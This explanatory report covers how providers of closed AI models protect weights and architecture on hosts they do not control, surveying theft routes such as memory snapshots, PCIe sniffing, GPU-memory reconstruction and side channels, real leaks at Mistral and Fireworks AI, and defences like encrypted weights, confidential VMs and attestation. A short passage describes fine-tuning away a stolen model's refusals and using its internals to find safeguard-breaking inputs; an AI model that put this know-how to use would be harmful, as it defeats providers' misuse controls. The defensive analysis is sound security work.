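# Protecting a closed AI model's weights and design when others host it

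## The parties, the model's secrets and the conflict over privacy

A closed model is an AI model whose owner does not release its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model answers. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are closed, whereas anyone may download and run an open-weights model. The owner of a closed model usually runs it on its own machines or a cloud company's, and customers send their text there. Some customers cannot do this because of law, contract or distrust. They want the model on machines that they or a third party control, but whoever controls a machine can ordinarily copy what is on it. To address this, engineers have proposed special hardware, computation on encrypted numbers, splitting the model between two processors, and servers that a vendor runs inside the customer's building.

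A hypothetical bank may not send client files outside its building, but its lending staff want to use a closed model with one trillion parameters to answer questions about them. That size is realistic. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's maker, Anthropic, gives a range from hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters for the largest models. Turkish banks face a similar but looser rule. An executive of one of them, Akbank, explained in December 2026 that local rules require them to keep systems and data inside the country, according to Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026).

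### Parameters, architecture and inference

A neural network consists of layers, and a layer of two neurons is enough to show what the provider has to protect. The layer receives a list of numbers x and returns a list y by the rule

y = Wx + b

Here W is a grid of weights and b is a list of biases, which are constants added to the weighted sums of the inputs. Suppose the layer has two inputs and two neurons. The first neuron has weights 2 and −1 and bias 1, and the second has weights 0.5 and 3 and bias −2. For the input x = (4, 1), the first neuron gives 2·4 − 1·1 + 1 = 8 and the second gives 0.5·4 + 3·1 − 2 = 3, so y = (8, 3). The layer has six parameters in total, made up of four weights and two biases.

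A language model chains many layers together, with simple non-linear steps between them, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Without those steps, the whole chain would reduce to a single layer. The grids are also much larger. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons has 100 million weights, so a trillion weights would require about 10,000 such layers. At two bytes per weight, the bank's model occupies two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive.

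Pattern Labs and Anthropic define the architecture as, in essence, the precise order and layout of the model's mathematical operations. For the toy layer, it is "two inputs, two neurons, multiply and add". For a large model, it includes the number and size of the layers, the type of attention (the operation that relates each word to other words in the text) and the number of experts (parallel blocks, of which only a few run for any given word). The weights are much the larger of the two secrets, with terabytes of numbers that mean little without the architecture. An engineer could write down the architecture in a few pages or memorize it.

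Inference means running the trained model on an input to get an output. Software first cuts the bank's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model's layers process these lists and produce a score for every possible next token. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 passes, and each pass combines numbers derived from the client file with the weights.

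That meeting causes the difficulty. To arrive at 8 in the example, the processor has to multiply 2 by 4. Ordinary encryption would replace the weight 2 with bits that look random, and multiplying those bits by 4 and decrypting the result would not give 8. Such encryption can protect the weights on a disk and the prompt on a network cable, but both must be readable during the computation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore treat full access to inputs, outputs and weights as a requirement of inference. They mention one family of exceptions, homomorphic encryption, which computes on numbers without decrypting them, but in June 2025 they judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference needs.

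The model's secrecy therefore depends on who can read the machine's memory at that moment. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review of how companies serve language models, lists platform administrators among the threats because those with full privileges can inspect raw memory and extract prompts or weights. One hardware remedy is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor whose memory even the administrator should be unable to read.

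### Provider, host and customer

Three parties take part in every inference, though two of them are sometimes the same organisation. The model provider owns the weights and the architecture and wants to hide both from everyone else. The customer, here the bank, owns the prompts and documents and wants to hide them and the answers from the provider and any outside host. The host controls the machines. It may have no secrets of its own to protect, but it benefits from being unable to read the other parties' secrets because it then cannot leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the provider and the customer as each wanting confidentiality without having to trust anyone else in the arrangement.

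How the roles fall together decides who is exposed. The table shows the usual cases for the bank, assuming no special protection.

| Arrangement | Who controls the machines | Who can read the weights | Who can read the client files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own online service | Provider | Provider | Bank and provider |
| Closed model at a cloud company | Cloud company | Provider and cloud company | Bank, cloud company and, depending on the service, provider |
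| Closed model on the bank's servers | Bank | Provider and bank | Bank |
| Open-weights model on the bank's servers | Bank | Anyone | Bank |

These roles are not always separate. A company that trains its own model and runs it for its own staff plays all three, so the conflict disappears. If the bank fine-tunes a provider's model by training it further on the bank's own files, the new weights derive from both the model and the files, so the bank also has a reason to keep them from others. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that in such cases the model owner may be the organisation that adapted the model. Control of the machines can also be split, as when a cloud company administers servers in the bank's basement.

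How badly the host is expected to behave also matters. *ObfuscaTune* (2024), a proposal for running and fine-tuning a proprietary model on private data, assumes an "honest-but-curious" host, which does its job correctly but tries to find out more than it should. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make a harsher assumption, that the attacker controls everything outside the protected part of the machine. The harsher assumption seems to fit the bank better, because a provider that doesn't suspect the bank's board of theft may still worry about a single administrator or an intruder in the bank's network. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) give this reason for protecting models on customers' premises in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, noting that weaknesses in the local environment can lead to unauthorised access and theft.

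### What an API protects and what an installation protects

Providers usually sell access to a closed model through an API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's software send a prompt and receive an answer. The weights stay on servers that the provider chose. The bank's prompt is encrypted in transit, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can use it, and from then on the bank depends on a contract to protect it. The provider may promise to delete the text or never to train on it, but the bank ordinarily has no way to check.

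Installing the model on the bank's servers keeps the client files in the building, but now the provider has to rely on a contract. A licence can forbid copying, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so the provider might never notice, and a court order can't reliably recover every copy of two terabytes of weights.

A reference architecture from the chip maker NVIDIA, for running closed models in customers' own environments, compares three ways to deploy a model. According to NVIDIA, an API protects the provider's intellectual property, running open weights in an environment the customer controls protects the customer's data, and NVIDIA's own confidential-computing technology protects both. Few people would dispute the first two claims, which describe common practice. The third is a vendor's description of its own product and needs testing.

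The bank could instead run an open model, which would leave no provider's secret to protect. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that companies considering open models need more technical expertise and may miss the best capabilities in areas such as coding and financial analysis. Smaller models somewhat reduce the need for expertise. PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* describes several released in November 2026 that fit on a laptop or a single chip, though a model of that size is a different product from the trillion-parameter model the bank wanted.

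Running a model locally does not by itself keep prompts private. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examined four families of open-weights models on two consumer platforms. The software that reads model files did not crash in more than 12 million automated tests. But the confidentiality of prompts also depended on how long they remained in memory, what the software wrote to disk and how well it separated one client program from another. A bank's data centre should do better than these consumer programs, though the bank would have to make sure of that.

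### Evidence that customers want something else

JPMorgan, Citi and Goldman Sachs restricted the use of cloud models in 2023, according to *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), which proposes a method for hiding prompts from a cloud host. By 2026 the large banks' demands were more specific. Eight members of a US financial-sector group spent months telling Anthropic what they would need before running its most capable models, beginning with "who holds the data, who holds the keys", as its president put it in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026).

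The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use*, published on 14 September 2026, is the broadest account of customers restricting their use of a model. In June, Anthropic had decided to keep the usage logs of Fable, its flagship model, for 30 days to detect misuse. Several large companies responded by limiting what they used Fable for, in different ways.

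Some companies turned to models they could run themselves. Nvidia reserved Fable for less sensitive projects, such as open-source software, and preferred its own Nemotron models for central functions like tracking its supply chain, according to Infobae's *Nvidia, Palantir y más empresas le están cerrando la puerta* (2026). The aerospace company Northrop Grumman ran open models on servers with no connection to outside networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. Others kept using closed models but restricted the data they put into them. The drug maker Novo Nordisk still used Claude but banned proprietary data from it, and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton barred its staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, sought better terms.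 It left Fable out of its products until Anthropic offered binding guarantees to keep no data, and meanwhile continued to offer GPT-6 Astra under such guarantees. A large US utility cancelled its test of Fable.

This is decent evidence of distrust and weaker evidence that customers want to run closed models on their own machines. The account rests on people familiar with the matter, and NDTV's *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears*, a syndicated Reuters story, adds that the three companies and both AI developers did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Anthropic and OpenAI say that by default they do not train on business customers' data. Palantir's complaint was about retention, which a contract could settle without moving the model. In November 2026, Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic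 had since let business customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Inference still runs in the same place as before.

A launch on 2 December 2026 is more relevant to a customer like the bank, whose rule concerns location. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic announced that Claude could run inside customers' own data centres, on equipment that Amazon installs and manages. The organisations they named included Akbank, a Brazilian legal-software firm and the oil company Petrobras. Reports differ on whether Akbank is already using the service. Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) says it is, while Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) says Akbank is looking at it closely. Petrobras was still considering whether the service was feasible and worth the money.

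### Five questions to ask of every method

Researchers have listed what a solution must achieve. *ObfuscaTune* sets four requirements: the model stays confidential, the data stay confidential, the results remain comparable, and the method uses an acceptable amount of time, memory and communication. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* describes an "impossible trinity" of model privacy, unchanged outputs and efficiency, because improving one tends to worsen another. Neither list includes the labour a method requires, which may well determine whether a bank adopts it. Adding labour to the four requirements gives five questions to ask about a method.

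1. What does the host learn of the model? The answer may be everything, or only the architecture, or a few measurements such as the sizes of layers. Hidden weights are also no guarantee against imitation: Huang and colleagues found that attackers could build a working replica of a model whose top layer alone was secret, by querying that layer and training on its answers.

2. What does the provider learn of the data? Besides the text itself there is metadata, such as how often the bank's staff use the model, at what hours and for what kinds of request. The US telecoms company C Spire has contracts that forbid training on its data but permit the collection of technical usage data, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company is unsure what this includes.

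3. Do the outputs change? Some methods run the same arithmetic in a safer place and leave the answers alone. Others approximate or disguise the numbers, and then someone has to measure how much accuracy the model loses.

4. What does it cost in speed? A method that halves the number of answers per second roughly doubles the number of chips the bank must buy for the same traffic.

5. Who must do what work? The provider may have to rewrite its model or its serving software, the bank may have to hire specialists, and one of them has to handle updates and failures for as long as the service runs.

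A method is low-touch if it needs little change to the model or the serving software, little specialist work from the customer and no standing access by the provider. If the provider's engineers had a permanent login to the bank's servers, the bank's own staff would have very little to do, but the method would not be low-touch, and it would probably also break the bank's rule on client files.

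## What a host learns by running an unprotected model

Suppose the provider sends the bank its trillion-parameter model as an ordinary installation, protected only by a licence. The bank's administrators have full privileges on the machines, so they can obtain both the weights and the architecture. They can do this at several places the model passes through before it answers a question.

### From the delivered file to the running program

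The delivery consists of weight files, a short configuration file and a serving program, which loads the weights and handles requests. An administrator can copy all of these from the disk with an ordinary file command. Encrypting the disk makes little difference, because it protects a stolen drive, but a running machine holds the key and decrypts files for any user with sufficient rights. If the provider encrypted the weight files separately and hid the key in its serving program, the key would still be on the bank's machine, where an administrator could search for it or wait for the program to decrypt the weights.

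The serving program reads the weights into main memory at start-up, and an administrator can save that memory to a file. If the program runs in a virtual machine, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical computer among several virtual ones) can take a snapshot from outside, and the virtual machine's logs may not show it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists the hypervisor, the host's operating system, another tenant and someone with physical access among the parties who could read an unprotected model with sufficient privileges. They could also read the prompts, the answers and the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens.

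The weights travel to the GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, over a connection called PCIe. *Hermes Attack* (2020) showed that this traffic alone is enough to steal a model. The researchers worked out the undocumented format of the data packets, put the relevant ones in the right order, and rebuilt whole networks on three NVIDIA platforms with the same accuracy as the originals.

The weights stay in GPU memory until the service shuts down. An administrator who controls the GPU's driver can read them there, or alter the serving program so that it writes them back to disk. The administrator can also learn from the running program what the weight files leave out, such as the order of operations, the non-linear steps between layers and the rule for choosing experts. One way is to use the profiling tools that developers use to list each operation on a GPU and its duration.

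### How names and shapes disclose the architecture

For most models, the configuration file describes the architecture, so an administrator would not need a profiler to learn it. The file typically gives the number of layers, their width, the number of attention heads (parallel units within the attention operation), the vocabulary size and, for models with experts, how many exist and how many run for each token. The serving program needs these values to set up the calculation.

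Deleting the configuration file would not hide much, because weight files store grids of numbers, called tensors, usually with a name and a shape for each. An error message on a Fireworks AI help page, *Access issues*, shows how much one entry reveals. Fireworks runs models for other companies, and the message concerns a customer's fine-tuned addition to a Llama model. It lists the shape of the tensor `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.lora_A.weight` as 16 by 4,096 instead of the expected 16 by 8,192. A reader learns that the tensor belongs to the first layer (programmers count from zero), that it modifies the attention operation's query grid and that the model is 4,096 numbers wide. The shapes differed because the customer had tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, while the system was set up for the 70-billion one. A provider could replace the names with random strings, but the shapes would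 remain, and the same set of shapes would recur once per layer.

From the layer count L and the width d, the host can estimate the size of a standard transformer, the design behind most language models. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part has four d by d grids of weights, for queries, keys, values and output, or 4d² weights in total. The feed-forward part usually expands a list of d numbers to 4d and shrinks it back to d, so its two grids have 4d² weights each, or 8d² in total. A layer therefore has about 12d² weights, and the model about 12Ld². The estimate leaves out the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers and back.

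| Model | L | d | 12Ld² | Actual parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, smaller | 32 | 4,096 | 6.4 billion | 8 billion |
| Llama 3.1, larger | 80 | 8,192 | 64 billion | 71 billion |
| Hypothetical mixture of experts | 60 | 8,000 | 46 billion | 998 billion |

Embeddings of about one billion parameters make up most of the shortfall for the smaller Llama. Most of the larger model's shortfall comes from a feed-forward part bigger than the standard 8d² parameters.

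The rule greatly undercounts the weights in a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces the single feed-forward part of each layer with many alternatives, called experts. The hypothetical model in the table has 128 experts per layer, each with two grids of 8,000 by 8,000. The experts in one layer hold 128 × 2 × 8,000² = 16.4 billion weights, and those in all 60 layers hold 983 billion. Attention adds 15 billion. If four experts run for each token, the active weights come to 12d² per layer, so 12Ld² gives the 46 billion parameters used for one token and leaves out the other 952 billion. A host with the files can avoid this error by counting the experts' tensors or checking the size of the files.

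### Copying takes minutes

Providers often reduce weights to one byte each before serving a model, which would halve the bank's two terabytes to one. Copying one terabyte takes about 13 minutes over a link that carries ten billion bits a second, and about 22 hours at a hundredth of that speed.

The slower figure matters more for an intruder, who may need to keep the traffic small enough to escape notice. A bank that monitors its outgoing traffic has a fair chance of spotting a terabyte leaving. The provider can't rely on this monitoring to catch the bank itself, because the bank runs it and the bank's administrators can copy the files to a spare drive without using an outside network. A description of the architecture fills only a few pages, which is too little data for any traffic monitor to catch reliably.

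### Why the weights are easy to find in GPU memory

An attacker who cannot reach the files may still obtain a raw copy of GPU memory, a long run of bytes with no names or shapes attached. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains why such a copy is easier to interpret than it sounds. Common serving software, such as PyTorch and vLLM, reserves memory in large continuous blocks because this is fast. It loads the layers in the order they appear in the model, and the weights then stay in place unchanged. The GPU reads them in the same order for every token. An attacker can therefore copy parts of the same memory repeatedly and piece them together.

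Jain and colleagues measured this regularity. GPU memory is divided into pages, which were two megabytes each in their tests. Software can scatter a tensor over distant pages, but by default it rarely did. About 91% of the address ranges of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lay on adjacent physical pages, as did 96% of those of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In a sample of successive layers, the starting addresses were evenly spaced.

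The researchers then tried to rebuild models from raw copies of GPU memory. They made the copies with an earlier technique called TunnelS, in which a modified NVIDIA driver on another machine reads the memory through PCIe capacity that the model leaves idle. The link can carry 32 gigabytes a second, but traffic peaked at 6 while the weights were loading and fell well below that during inference. They grouped adjacent pages into segments and reordered the segments until the model gave the right answer to a known input. They could reconstruct models of up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours.

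That is only about 1% of the bank's model, and the method would be hard to extend to the rest, because ten segments have 3.6 million possible orders and twenty have more than two quintillion. The test also gave the attacker the architecture in advance. But these difficulties apply to an outsider. A host that administers the serving machine can look up which page holds which tensor, so it doesn't need to reassemble anything. Jain and colleagues propose scattering the weights across memory as a defence, but they exclude such a host from the threats it is meant to stop.

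### Inferring the architecture when the contents are hidden

Even if the provider could encrypt everything in memory, the host could still observe when the processor reads memory, how much it reads and how much power it draws. Suppose the memory traffic for each token comes in 80 similar bursts of 805 megabytes. At one byte per weight, each burst corresponds to a layer of 805 million parameters, and the 12d² rule gives a width of √(805 million ÷ 12), or about 8,190. The host now has good estimates of the number of layers (L) and the width (d) without reading any weights. Real traffic is messier because several GPUs may share a layer and a mixture-of-experts model reads only the experts selected for each token.

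Researchers have carried out these attacks since at least 2019, mostly on networks that recognise images. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) assumes an attacker who has the device and monitors its PCIe and memory connections. The attacker sees only the addresses the processor requests, so encrypting the data does not stop the attack. *NeuroPlug* (2024) sorts attacks on architecture by whether they measure the number of memory accesses, the distance between them, their timing or the volume of data. One of these attacks, Cache Telepathy, monitors a processor's cache to estimate how often a program calls its multiplication routine, and works out the layers' sizes from that.

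A host can also learn about a model's design by recording the hardware's power use or electromagnetic emissions. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes how an attacker interprets such a recording. Convolutions, the main operation in many image networks, appear as repeating peaks, and the step that replaces negative numbers with zero appears as sharp spikes. The attacker counts the repetitions to get the number of layers and uses their duration to estimate the number of neurons. Counting is harder on hardware that does many operations at once, such as a data-centre GPU.

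An attacker may be able to recover parts of a model's design without a probe, because software can read a processor's power use. An attack called Gamma-Knife used such readings to recover filter sizes, network depth and the type of non-linear step. According to *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024), it was about 90% accurate on VGGNet, ResNet, GoogleNet and MobileNet. These are well-known image networks with published designs, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a design that nobody outside the provider has seen.

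The evidence on language models is thinner. *Energon* (2025) recorded the power use and temperature of an NVIDIA A40 GPU while it ran transformers for two minutes at a time. A trained classifier first predicted the number of attention heads and then, among models with that number of heads, the number of layers. Such a classifier can choose only among the configurations in its training data, which seriously limits its use against an unpublished model. *Kraken* (2026) targets the weights themselves through a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. It also demonstrates for the first time that emissions from a consumer GPU running a language model can be measured in the far field, beyond the immediate surroundings of the chip. Measuring emissions is still far short of recovering a trillion weights, although *Kraken* notes that in many practical settings an attacker needs only some of them.

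*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of protected hardware for AI agents, notes that nobody has systematically studied how attention and the KV cache leak information through memory access inside trusted execution environments. A provider that encrypts its model should probably assume that a determined host will learn the model's rough dimensions. An unusual attention mechanism or a new way of choosing experts seems more likely to stay secret, since no catalogue of known designs would contain it. Jain and colleagues cautiously avoid relying on the secrecy of any of the architecture.

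### What possession allows that an API does not

With the weights and the architecture, the bank has the model itself. Through an API, it would have access only as long as the provider allowed it, and could at best use the model's answers to train an imitation, which would usually be weaker.

The host can then run the model without limit and without paying per token. Jain and colleagues say that a competitor could serve a stolen model at "negligible marginal cost". The competitor would avoid the cost of training but would still need hardware. A terabyte of weights fills at least 22 of the 46-gigabyte GPUs they used, before counting the memory needed for users' prompts. A thief starting from nothing would have to buy or rent these machines, but a host already has them.

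A holder of the weights can also fine-tune the model for purposes the provider would refuse. The provider applies its filters, misuse logs and account bans on its own servers, so they do not cover a copy hosted elsewhere. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from training, and further training on examples of complying with such requests can weaken or remove it. If the model could help someone write attack software, such misuse may worry the provider and the public more than lost revenue does.

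The host can also study the model's internals. A competitor could learn which design choices made the model work. An attacker could compute exactly how each change to an input alters the output and use this to search for inputs that break the model's safeguards. The attacker could then try those inputs on the provider's live service, which runs the same weights.

Finally, the holder can sell copies of the weights, and the provider can't cancel them. A company can, however, cut off stolen API access. The security company Wiz traced two cases in which criminals obtained companies' keys to AI models, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). In one case, the criminals made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours before the company fixed the problem and the calls stopped. Stolen weights do lose value, since the thief gets no updates and better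 models keep appearing, but that helps the provider little if its newest model was stolen.

### Theft by a host and theft through a host

The organisation that runs the machines, or someone on its staff, may copy the model (theft by a host), or an outsider may break in and use the host's access to copy it (theft through a host). A contract can deter the host, but it doesn't bind the outsider.

The leak of a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024 is an early example of theft by a host's employee. A language model called "miqu" appeared online, and users speculated that Mistral had released it covertly. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then wrote on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The leaked copy was watermarked and quantised,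 meaning that it stored each weight in fewer bits. Mensch described it as an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". Mistral had trained it from Meta's Llama 2 and finished the main training by the time it released its first language model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

Mistral seems to have done little to prevent the leak, so the case doesn't show how well a serious defence would work. It shows that a provider can trust a customer and still lose a model through one of the customer's employees. The model was old but still had value. The Decoder reports that it beat the other open models of the time in most tests, and every language model except GPT-4 in one benchmark.

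In October 2026, an outsider stole customers' secrets from Fireworks AI, a model host. Fireworks mainly runs open models, but customers can also put their own weights on its machines, as Microsoft's *Enable Fireworks models* describes. On 6 October the company discovered that the outsider was using its internal credentials to read secrets, such as access keys, that customers had stored for evaluation jobs. In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*).

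On 9 November, Fireworks withdrew part of that assurance. It now reported an impact on "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) ties this finding to the investigation of the early-October intrusion. Greig reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) that in a second intrusion, on 24 October, an attacker used a breach at an outside cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and run an unauthorised program there, which affected more customer data. Fireworks' customers therefore also depended on that provider's security.

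"Incomplete" could mean either parts of finished models or whole files from unfinished training runs. A thief may need only part of a model. Many companies fine-tune an open model by leaving its large grids unchanged and training a pair of thin grids beside each one. In the Llama example above, the pair for one 4,096-by-4,096 grid has 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the large grid's 16.8 million. Anyone can download the open model, so a thief who takes only the thin grids can assemble the customer's whole model.

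Fireworks attributed the activity to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models, so the weights may have been incidental. According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, Fireworks also said it had no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from its inference service, which by default does not keep them. Yet David reports that Notion, a customer that makes workplace software, said the exposed data included transcripts of chats with its AI. Both statements can be true, because Notion had also used Fireworks to classify its customers' AI use, and transcripts stored for that purpose are a dataset rather than inference traffic.

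Hosts other than Fireworks have also had security incidents. Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported incidents between October and early November 2026, though Infobae reports that Wiz found no common flaw and could not attribute them all to one group. In 2024, Wiz's researchers broke into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core to test them, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). They uploaded malicious models, escaped from the software containers meant to separate customers, and reached other customers' models and data. All three companies then worked with Wiz to fix the flaws.

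None of these attackers is known to have needed a PCIe probe or a copy of GPU memory. At Fireworks, working credentials were enough to get in. A provider therefore has to protect the stored file before addressing subtler leaks, by delivering the weights in a form that neither the host nor someone with the host's passwords can decrypt.

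## Encrypted weights released only to verified hardware

The simplest way to protect a delivered model is to encrypt the weight files and send the key separately. This protects the files on the bank's disk, but not the decrypted weights in the machine's memory. To protect those weights from the host, a provider can release the key only to a machine that runs approved software and has processors that keep administrators out of memory.

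### An encrypted model file

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends Safetensors, a common file format for weights. A Safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, shape and position of every tensor, followed by the numbers themselves. CryptoTensors leaves the header readable and encrypts the numbers. It encrypts each tensor under its own random key with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects later changes. It then encrypts all these keys with a single master key and stores the encrypted keys in the header. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has 707 tensors, so its file contains 707 encrypted keys. These keys are useless without the master key, so the provider could even publish the file.

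An encrypted tensor takes up as much space as the original, so existing software can still look up its position and load it individually. The additions make the Qwen3 file only 178 kilobytes larger. However, anyone with the file can read the tensors' names and shapes, which reveal most of the architecture. Encrypting the header as well would hide them, but the software would then have to decrypt the whole file before using any of it.

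The provider also writes access rules into the header and signs it, so that nobody can alter the rules unnoticed. When the bank starts the model, the loading software checks the signature and a set of local rules, such as which device it may run on. It then sends the header and measurements of the machine to a key broker, a server that applies a second set of rules before returning the master key. The local rules give little protection against the bank, because an administrator can modify the loading software to skip them. The broker's rules rely on the measurements, which an administrator could also fake on an ordinary machine.

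Zhu and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models on a server with a hard drive. With NumPy, a common numerical library, the largest model took 95 seconds to load when encrypted and 41 seconds when unencrypted. With PyTorch, the times were 95 and 1.6 seconds, but little of that increase came from decryption. For a sample tensor, decryption took about 14% of the loading time, and copying and repackaging the data took nearly all the rest. Peak memory use with PyTorch tripled. At the same speed, the bank's two-terabyte model would take about 50 minutes to load, though a better implementation could avoid much of the copying.

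The software decrypts each tensor on first use and then keeps the readable version in memory, where a hypervisor snapshot would capture it. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the file but not the key, such as a thief with a stolen drive. That assumption doesn't fit the bank, which needs the key to run the model, and it may not fit an outside intruder. The intruder at Fireworks AI was reading customers' stored secrets and would have obtained a master key kept among them.

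### Memory closed to the administrator

A confidential virtual machine prevents the administrator of the physical computer from reading the data in its memory. The processor encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts it inside the chip, with a key the administrator cannot obtain. An administrator who saves the memory to a file gets random-looking bits.

Intel's technology for protecting a virtual machine from the hypervisor is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Documentation from the cloud company Verda describes both. With TDX, the memory controller uses a separate encryption key for each virtual machine, and Intel-signed code sits between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. The hypervisor can schedule or stop the virtual machine but cannot read its memory or registers. Even with encryption, a hypervisor could do damage by restoring an old copy of a memory page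 or swapping one page for another. AMD's processors prevent this by keeping a table of which page belongs where. They also encrypt the registers whenever control passes to the hypervisor.

Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. With SGX, the provider has less software to trust, since a confidential virtual machine includes a complete operating system whose flaws could expose the weights. But Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found TDX considerably easier to work with, because programs run in it as they do on ordinary Linux, while SGX needs an extra software layer that does not fully support every system call.

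A trillion-parameter model also needs GPUs, so the protection has to extend to them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for accelerators with their own protection. In one, only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, and the main processor passes along data it cannot read. In the other, a protected virtual machine on the main processor decrypts the weights, then re-encrypts them and sends them to the accelerator. NVIDIA's technology uses the second design. Software in the virtual machine encrypts each piece of data and copies it to a shared staging area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Someone recording the PCIe traffic, as in the Hermes Attack, would capture only encrypted data.

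A provider could instead attach a GPU without such features to a protected virtual machine and block all other access to the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not fully secure, because the data travel to the GPU unencrypted.

Protection inside the GPU varies by GPU model. Most of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the processor. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks outside access to this memory but may not encrypt the weights in it.

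| GPU | Memory in confidential mode | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Closed to outside access, not encrypted | Not encrypted in the eight-GPU mode |
| Blackwell with HBM (B200, B300) | Closed to outside access, apparently not encrypted | Encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted traffic between GPU and memory | One GPU per virtual machine as of August 2025 |
| Rubin | "Protected", with no public statement on encryption | Up to 72 GPUs in one protected domain |

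Sources conflict on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the B100 does, but they did not test one. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, reported that Blackwell's HBM holds readable data. They ran their tests on B300s at Tinfoil, a company that sells private inference. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) mention encrypted memory traffic only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips sit outside the processor's package. Verma and Drean's account is therefore more convincing. NVIDIA says that confidential mode protects GPU memory on Rubin, the newest generation, but does not say how.

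A provider can't examine much of this itself. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential mode, notes that NVIDIA has published the source code of some components but keeps most of the technology closed, inside the chip or in programs distributed without source code. The provider has to trust NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD instead of the bank's administrators.

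### From delivery to the first answer

The provider still needs to confirm remotely that the bank has switched these protections on. Attestation makes this possible through a signed hardware report of what is running. NVIDIA's reference architecture for closed models on customers' machines, last updated in June 2026, combines attestation with key release.

The report relies on measured boot. As the machine starts, it computes a fingerprint of each component with a hash function H, which turns a file of any length into a short number. It folds each fingerprint into a running value:

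new value = H(old value, fingerprint of the next component)

Changing the bootloader changes the resulting value and every value computed after it. Software can add to this chain but cannot set the value directly, so a tampered bootloader cannot restore the expected result. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the chain covers the kernel, the drivers, the serving program and any setting that matters to the policy.

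For the bank, a launch would follow the steps in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*:

1. The provider builds and signs a disk image for the virtual machine, containing the serving program, the attestation software and little else. It disables remote login and encrypts the weights. It also writes a policy that lists the hardware and software states in which the machine may receive the key.

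2. The bank's staff set up the host, switch the GPUs to confidential mode and start the image. The encrypted weights may be part of the image, sit on an attached disk or arrive over the network after start-up.

3. A verifier, which is a service outside the virtual machine, sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.

4. Software in the virtual machine collects signed evidence from the CPU and the GPUs and ties it to the nonce. Each GPU has a private signing key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture.

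5. The verifier compares the evidence with approved values. It rejects unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and GPUs in the wrong mode. The nonce stops the bank from replaying a good report from last week.

6. If everything matches, the key server sends the model key to the virtual machine.

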